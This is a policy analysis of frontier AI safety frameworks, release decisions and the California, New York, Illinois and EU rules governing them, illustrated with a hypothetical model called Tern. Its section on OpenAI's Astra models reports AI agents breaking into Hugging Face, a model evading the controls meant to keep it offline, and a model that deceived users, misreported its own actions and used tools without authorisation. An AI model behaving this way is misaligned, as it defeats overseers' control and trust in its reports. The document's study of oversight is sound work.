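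A great deal can depend on how a company words a threshold. Anthropic's models cross the one for automated research if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace means fitting two such years into one:

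9 × 9 = 81, or an 81-fold gain in a year

If progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year without AI, and AI tools brought it back up to ninefold, then the tools have doubled the pace even though the trend looks unchanged. In its July revision, Anthropic specified that such a case doesn't count, because progress might continue at its old pace instead of accelerating. This is a reasonable view of where the danger lies. But the same threshold determines when Anthropic must submit its risk assessments to outside review, so changing the definition also changed the company's exposure to scrutiny.

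### Deciding on release

Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, in which it sets out the dangers of its models and explains why it believes the benefits justify them. Staff experts write the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out its safety policy, then make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any release plans that follow from it. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint board members, only after they have decided.

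If the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that rivals' models already create most of the danger, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves. This extra check is sensible because marginal risk is the easiest argument for a company under commercial pressure to make. However, two people, one of whom runs the company, still decide on ordinary releases.

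The Responsible Scaling Officer has a lot of power under this arrangement. The same person approves releases, decides what the policy means, proposes changes to it and receives reports that the company has broken it. Anthropic provides some protection by letting staff report a suspected breach anonymously or to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and by having a board member receive complaints about the officer's own conduct.

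At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership makes the final decision, which a board committee can review. At Google DeepMind, internal councils judge whether the safety case for a model is good enough. All three companies have one group assess the risk and another decide whether to accept it. Both groups are internal, apart from Anthropic's trustees and any outside directors. If Tern's developer copied any of these systems, no government official would have a vote at any stage.

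### What outsiders may see

Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with parts removed. It may cut material to comply with the law, protect trade secrets, keep dangerous information from spreading or preserve someone's privacy. Since July it has had to acknowledge each cut, and it aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them or other staff from raising safety concerns in public.

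The policy requires an outside expert to examine a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version has been cut so heavily that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust decides whether the cuts are that extensive. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review on its own initiative, and it must approve the choice of reviewer, so the company's managers don't have complete control.

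The terms for reviewers are fairly strong once a review begins. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there, and their organisation shouldn't depend on work from AI companies to survive. They see the whole report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, though the company may divide it among several reviewers. The policy asks them for a public commentary within 30 days, including an opinion on whether the cuts to the report were justified, but they can't delay a release. About once a year, a different outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

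OpenAI relies mainly on system cards, reports on a model's tests and safeguards that it publishes when it releases the model. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, came out with the model on 17 November and covers its biological, hacking and self-improvement abilities, its safeguards and the company's internal use of it. Outsiders can criticise the release decision after reading a card published that late, but they can't influence it. Google DeepMind has said that it aims to inform the appropriate authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk to public safety that the company hasn't dealt with. That wording leaves the company to decide whether to inform them.

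### Changing the terms when rivals move

A developer can both interpret and rewrite its own framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning. Anthropic issued four revisions in the five months after February 2026.

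Some of these changes are corrections that any new policy would need. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it lengthened the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush. Other changes are harder to assess. In May 2025, the company began applying stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, to some of its models. The same month, it narrowed the standard's security requirements so that they no longer covered theft of a model's files by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the dangers in question came mostly from jailbreaks or from the model itself. That may well be right, but Anthropic had to persuade only its own board, whereas an airline that relaxed a maintenance rule in the month it took effect would have to persuade a regulator.

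In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, establish that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

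The clause again rests on marginal risk. Strict safeguards on Tern would drive away honest customers and stop very few attacks if criminals could use a rival's model instead. The conditions prevent the company from weakening its safeguards quietly, but they do less to limit how far it can weaken them. Suppose that Tern's safeguards fail 1% of the time and a rival's fail 20% of the time. Tern's developer could let its own failure rate rise to 19% and still be more protective than the rival. Only the condition on overall risk could prevent this, and the developer estimates that risk itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made a different complaint about the April revision, that OpenAI had quietly dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models, meaning versions given further training for a particular use.

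Google DeepMind took a similar position two months before OpenAI. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it described its safeguards partly as recommendations to the whole industry and warned that its adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

Anthropic had promised more than either of them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that under the original 2023 policy the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of ability. The 2024 revision kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

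Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that commitment in its unconditional form. Anthropic now divides its safety measures into those it plans to carry out whatever others do and a more demanding set that it recommends to the whole industry. It says it "cannot commit to following" the more demanding measures "unilaterally."

A promise to delay survives in two situations, both of which concern models that have crossed the threshold for automated research:

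- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

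Neither promise covers the case that most worries people who study AI races, in which Anthropic has built a model of this kind and a rival with poor safeguards is two months behind. In that case Anthropic isn't clearly in the lead, and its competitors aren't all careful. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but every developer already has that freedom. The current policy also says that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

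Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which explains why the company rewrote its policy, gives three reasons. The first is that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished. The second reason is that the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the federal action that Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would prompt hadn't come. The third is that one company may be unable to meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to stop the most capable states is "currently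 not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community.

Anthropic adds that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose. It also argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

These are serious reasons, and a company that expects to break a promise does better to withdraw it openly. But the old policy had been useful. By Anthropic's account, the need to meet ASL-3 pushed it to build better classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, and other developers adopted similar frameworks within months. GovAI worries that other developers could now follow Anthropic again and weaken their own commitments. Anthropic also withdrew the promise before it had been seriously tested, since by its own account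 the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Its explanation is, in effect, an argument for giving the decision to someone else. Anthropic concludes in the new policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough.

### Marks from outside

In December 2025 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, which the researchers adapted from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The researchers supported their scores with quotations and reasons.

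Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

One criterion is whether a developer consults the public, or seeks guidance from regulators where there are any, when it sets its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. The companies had promised something close to this in Seoul. None of the twelve reached 25% on defining a risk tolerance in the first place. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could measure, so the public and regulators have little to comment on.

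The low marks for risk analysis are easier to excuse than those for governance. Even the best practices combined would earn only 39% for risk analysis, which suggests that the methods don't exist yet. In governance, the best practices would earn 75%, but the median company scored 20%. Immature science can't explain that gap, because appointing a senior risk officer or an internal auditor doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. Yet the median score for having a risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero for internal audit.

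The study's researchers acknowledge its limits. They scored what the documents promise, not what the companies do, so a developer with careful engineers and a vague document would score badly. They looked for the presence of a commitment more than its quality, and many of the scores involved judgement. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite, but the researchers had already noticed that several developers measured their risk against competitors and that some had weakened commitments without clear justification.

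### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI twice slowed its most advanced model family, Astra, on its own initiative. The first time, on 7 August, it paused internal work on Astra because tests suggested that the model might reach the Critical level for hacking in the company's safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said this might be the first time that a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns, and contrasted it with the promise Anthropic had dropped in February. A White House official said that OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily.

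OpenAI was also responding to an incident in July, when its own AI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that by 18 August OpenAI had isolated risky work from the internet and built a monitoring system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. Its largest planned training run of one kind remained on hold. The new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework as well, this time because of its own incident rather than a rival's release.

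On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, which had been written more than a year earlier. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that designation.

The second decision is harder to trace to any document. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the planned October release of an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a system does what people intend. According to her account, as relayed in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than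 its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also had trouble with what OpenAI calls scope authorisation. It went ahead with tasks without asking the user, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe.

The fault may have been connected to an improvement in the model. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes progress on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Customers want an agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle but stops if the obstacle is a missing permission. Jain said this balance was hard to find. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the regression while continuing to refine the underlying model.

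Jain explained the decision in public, but press accounts attribute it to the company without naming who made it. Under the framework, the choice would belong to OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. Yet deception and overstepping permission aren't among the three categories for which the framework sets thresholds. Jain spoke instead of a "bar" that the model "didn't quite meet". OpenAI apparently held the model back under its own standard, which was stricter than its published thresholds. That is to its credit, but it also means that an outsider couldn't have predicted the decision from the framework, or complained of a breach if the company had released the model.

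Outside testers had already found related behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI did release. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found the model more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. In such an attack, an intruder tampers with software that other people will install.

Circumstances may have made the delay easier, because they gave OpenAI strong reasons of its own not to launch an agent that ignored its limits. Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk had endorsed the idea. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model, still in training, got round the controls that were supposed to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring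 system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training run. It then suspended training and testing of its most powerful models, along with any use of them that involved tools.

The pause was short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 between two and seven weeks earlier. OpenAI advertised the new model as better than Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, and far cheaper. At the time, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public.

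## State laws in California and New York that require disclosure

Until 2026, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked little beyond bad publicity. SB 53, a California law that took effect that January, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and lets the state's Attorney General sue those that don't. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. California's legislators had first tried to impose a stronger duty to take reasonable care that models don't cause disasters, and New York's had passed a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, but the current laws include neither.

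### The duty of care that California dropped

Senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). The bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to put safeguards in place against critical harm, which included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. It also barred them from releasing a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable such harm.

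Reasonable care is the usual test in negligence cases, and means roughly what a sensible person would do in the same position. Under SB 1047 the developer would still have written its own safety protocol, run its own tests and made the first decision on release, but a court could have overruled it. The court would have considered, among other factors, whether the protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with similarly powerful models. If most rivals required their safeguards to stop 99% of hacking requests and Tern's developer required only 90%, the gap would have counted against it even if it had fully followed its own protocol.

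The Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $300 million of computing power, the maximum fines would have been $30 million and $90 million. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year, under rules approved by a new state board.

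Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Michigan Public (2024) reported that he worried its stringent requirements could burden California's leading AI companies. His veto message, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), focuses on which models the bill covered. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones it covered, while a large model would face strict standards even in its most basic uses. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

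Newsom then commissioned a report from a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in June 2025 and argued for transparency. It compared developers' private knowledge of their models to the tobacco industry's knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer, which the industry concealed. If outsiders could see how developers assess their risks, legislators would have better evidence for any later rules. The group also favoured incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation.

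The central duty in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), Wiener's second bill, is to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, such as thresholds, safeguards and security, but the approach doesn't have to meet any standard. The bill mentions care only in its opening findings, where legislators observe that everyone's safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

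The bill shrank further before it passed. The Assembly committee lists what had gone by September 2025:

- independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- a maximum penalty of $10 million, now $1 million;
- full coverage of developers with over $100 million in yearly revenue, now $500 million;
- the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. His main published objection to SB 1047 applies at least as well to SB 53, which uses the same computation threshold and adds a revenue test. The working group had specifically cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, because a small firm can build an influential model, as China's DeepSeek had shown. Three trade groups quoted that passage when they asked for amendments. SB 53's coverage is, if anything, narrower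 than SB 1047's, but the duty it imposes is different.

Anthropic, which supported SB 53, contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. The phrase describes some of SB 1047, such as the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, but not its duty of care, which let developers choose their methods.

The duty was dropped from the bill, but SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place, so someone injured through the use of Tern can still sue for negligence. A negligence suit ordinarily has to wait for an injury, though. The bigger loss was the Attorney General's chance to argue in court, before a disaster, that a model was too dangerous to release.

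### What SB 53 leaves to the developer

The California Legislature made the first of the nine decisions and most of the second. For the other seven, it mainly required developers to explain their decisions.

| Decision | What the statute fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Over 10²⁶ training operations; full duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Nothing |
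| Which harms | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident by listed routes | Whether to cover more |
| Acceptable risk | No limit | The limit, if any |
| Capability thresholds | A duty to describe them | Where they lie |
| Tests | A duty to summarise the results by the day of release | Which tests, and how to run them |
| Safeguards | A duty to describe them, including security for model files | Their design and strictness |
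| Sufficient evidence | A duty to describe the review that precedes release | Whether the evidence is good enough |
| Outside checks | A duty to describe the approach and disclose how far outsiders took part | Whether to hire anyone, and whom |
| Release or withdrawal | No power for officials to block a release | Everything |

Developers must count later training as well as the original run towards the computation threshold. Tern's first run took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, too few for the law to apply. If its developer then spent another 8 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and Tern would be a frontier model. Counting later training partly addresses the problem that o1 exposed, but a model that gains its ability by reasoning for longer after training can still fall below the threshold. From 2027 the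 state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can change them.

The definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight". If a gang directed an attack on hospitals and used Tern to find the flaws and write the code, the attack probably wouldn't qualify, however much damage it did. SB 1047 also covered models that gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure.

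The definition excludes harm from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, unless the other source is a general-purpose AI model. Tern's developer could therefore cite a textbook as the other source, but not a rival's model. Some safety frameworks are less strict and allow developers to cite rivals' models.

Smaller companies that train frontier models must report incidents and publish a few basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses, but they don't need a safety framework. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

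A developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident count as critical only if someone has already been hurt or a catastrophe has happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

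Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and the maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company with full duties. The trade groups still thought this was too much for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct their mistakes. A developer that breaks its framework is liable even if there is no harm or imminent threat, whereas the large fines in SB 1047 required one or the other.

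### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) changed in a similar way after the legislature passed it. The version passed in June 2025 required developers to have safety plans and barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged the risk first, and the state could have challenged their judgement in court. Penalties for breaking the Act's main requirements were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

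Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that California's wording replaced much of the text, including its definition of covered models. The amendments removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and instead require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. They also lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

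Suppose Tern's developer follows its framework exactly and releases a model that most outside experts consider reckless. Under the first version of the RAISE Act, New York could have argued in court that the risk was unreasonable. Under the final version, it would have to show that the developer had broken its framework or another specific duty. The change is defensible, because a judge would have had to decide what risk was reasonable in a field without agreed tests, and a developer couldn't have known the answer before release. But judges already assess reasonable care in other difficult technical fields, such as medicine, and the final law doesn't call on them to do so for AI.

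New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, giving developers 72 hours rather than California's 15 days. As *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will also be able to make rules, a power that California removed from its bill. The office might eventually require more detail than developers would volunteer. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody yet knows how much the office will use this power.

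Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to make large developers hire an independent party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), a requirement that California had dropped. Most of its other duties follow California's and New York's. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Congress could still displace all three laws.

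### The incentive to promise little

Suppose two large companies each build a model like Tern. Company A has published a promise that any model able to take over five of ten test networks won't get a general release until it has stronger safeguards. Company B has promised safeguards "appropriate to the risk". Both models take over six networks, and both companies release them behind the same classifier, so the public faces the same danger from each. Company A has broken the law and could owe $1 million, but Company B probably hasn't. This gives Company A a reason to make its promise vaguer the next year.

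SB 53 requires a firm both to make a plan and to follow it, as Coglianese and Lazer thought necessary for costly precautions. But a firm that knows it must follow its plan can put less in it, and many frameworks were already vague before the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, who summed up the law as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

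Anthropic, which supported the bill, argued the opposite. It said that without a legal duty, companies would have more and more reason to cut back their safety and disclosure work to compete as their models grew more powerful. Once a promise is binding, each company has some assurance that its rivals are keeping theirs. Breaking one secretly also becomes risky, because employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents can report a violation to the Attorney General, with legal protection against retaliation, and the company may not make materially misleading statements about its compliance.

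Requiring disclosure helps prevent companies from breaking their promises in secret, but does little to stop them from weakening those promises openly. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to accept the justification. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its unconditional commitment on safeguards in February 2026. Even if that commitment had been part of the framework the law requires, Anthropic could have withdrawn it by publishing the change and its reasons, which it did anyway.

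Public comparison may still raise standards. Customers, journalists and investors can now compare the frameworks of all the large developers, and Company B may find it uncomfortable to explain why its thresholds are so vague. SB 1047 would have let a court treat a protocol weaker than its rivals' as evidence of carelessness. Under SB 53, a weaker framework is just as lawful as a stronger one, provided that it covers the ten subjects. Illinois's auditors can't easily check whether Company B has kept its promises either, because the promises are too vague to measure.

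### Complaints against OpenAI

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required extra safeguards for a model with that rating, to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place before release.

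OpenAI denied any violation. As Nolan reports, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to the safety report released with the model, where it had explained that the safeguards were necessary only if high hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI's tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found that the model lacked this autonomy. The company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxies. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped international rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

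OpenAI had written the promise, interpreted it, chosen the proxy tests and judged the results. Before SB 53, its judgment would have been final. Now a court could decide what the promise meant, and good faith might not protect OpenAI. The statute excuses misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. Only the Attorney General can bring a case. His office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

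The Midas Project made a second accusation in September, over the Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, and hadn't done so. This claim should be easier to settle than a dispute about autonomy, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document. Neither accusation is known to have led to a penalty.

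When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the incident didn't trigger any of California's disclosure rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. The agents had escaped OpenAI's control, but SB 53 treats loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Legislators had narrowed several incident categories in this way in the final amendments. SB 1047 would probably have covered the break-in. It would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

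In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The state's legislative session was nearly over, and it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the cost could form a "moat" around established developers, though he thought the protections might also be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). His objection is weaker because SB 53's main duties don't apply to small firms. In November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in on two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

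## The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Regulators in the European Union can object to the content of a developer's safety framework, whereas California can penalise a developer for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one. Since August 2026, the EU regulators have been able to demand changes from a developer whose precautions are inadequate, and to fine it heavily. They don't approve models before release, and developers still set most of their own thresholds.

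The AI Act places broad legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with systemic risk in the EU. A Code of Practice describes one way to meet those duties. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), judges whether a developer has met them.

### The Act's duties and the drafting of the Code

Article 55 of the Act, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online guide, requires developers to test their models by state-of-the-art methods, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", report serious incidents and keep their models secure. The Act sets no limit on acceptable risk. It specifies adversarial testing, in which testers act as attackers, but otherwise leaves the choice of methods open.

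Tern took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is over the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. It can also designate other models, for example because they act with unusual autonomy. Tern's developer has to notify the Commission once it knows that it is building a model over the threshold, so officials should at least know that Tern exists before it goes on sale.

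The Code is voluntary. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), an analysis of how EU law treats systemic risk, describes signatories who follow the Code as presumed to comply with the Act. However, under the Code's own terms, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so the AI Office could find that a developer had followed the Code and still broken the law.

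Independent experts wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which was published on 10 July 2025. The chairs were Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Markus Anderljung, one of their six vice-chairs, had recommended with Koessler and Schuett that release decisions rest mainly on capability thresholds for now. The Code takes that approach and lets developers choose the thresholds.

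Companies, academics and campaigners commented on successive drafts. The first draft, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research. The final text lists four and leaves more to the developer's judgement on those two. Discrimination is now an example that developers must consider when they look for further risks, and the ability to automate research is one possible source of risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes considerable tension over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to fundamental rights. It calls the result a compromise, though one whose list of four risks barely mentions fundamental rights.

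The other change concerns model theft. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, still tied security to a level on a scale devised by RAND. The final version lets each developer define its own "Security Goal", though developers gained more freedom over how to secure their models than over which threats to guard against. The goal must cover outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation, which is close to RAND's description of the level used in the third draft.

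### From the list of risks to the decision to release

Tern's developer must first approve a safety framework internally, at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office the full text, so officials should have the document about a week before launch. They can object, but the developer doesn't need their consent to launch.

The Code requires developers that sign it to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. This overrides some of the companies' own choices. OpenAI's framework leaves out mass manipulation and Anthropic's thresholds leave out hacking by customers, but both companies signed the Code, so they must assess both. Developers decide which other risks are systemic. They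 must consider any relevant information the AI Office sends, so officials can raise a neglected risk but cannot add it to the list themselves.

The developer designs and runs the evaluations, and the Code sets a quality standard for them. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers they are worried about could. If attackers could give Tern hacking tools and fifty attempts at each network, the developer can't rely on a test that allowed only one attempt. The test team should also have about 20 business days for most risks and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

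The developer then has to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but it may do so in words, such as "unlikely" with "high" impact. An official couldn't compare that with a limit of one in 10,000. The official can still check the evidence, because the developer must hand over all the relevant results with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks.

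**Outside evaluators.** Independent experts must test the model as well, and they may not depend on the developer financially. The developer picks them and explains its choice to the AI Office. There are two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from trivial differences, and must open up no materially different route to harm.
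- The developer has searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then treat the missing tests as an added source of uncertainty.

The first exception lets a developer use any model that was on the market before July 2025 as the reference, even if that model never went through the Code's process, provided that the developer knows it well and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The second exception could become routine if there are few good evaluators and many releases. In both cases the developer decides whether the exception applies, and the AI Office sees the justification only when it receives the report on the model.

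For each of the four listed risks, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A promise of safeguards "appropriate to the risk", like Company B's in the last section, would not meet this requirement. The developer chooses where to set the tiers but must explain how they keep the risk acceptable. The AI Office can reject that explanation, but the Code sets no threshold of its own to compare the tiers with.

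The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that attackers get round, but the margin need only be "appropriate". Suppose that Tern's developer draws its line at five networks in ten and Tern takes over three. The developer must act as though Tern had crossed the line if the margin is two networks, but not if it is one. The AI Office could argue that the smaller margin was inappropriate only if it had its own view of how far the tests fall short.

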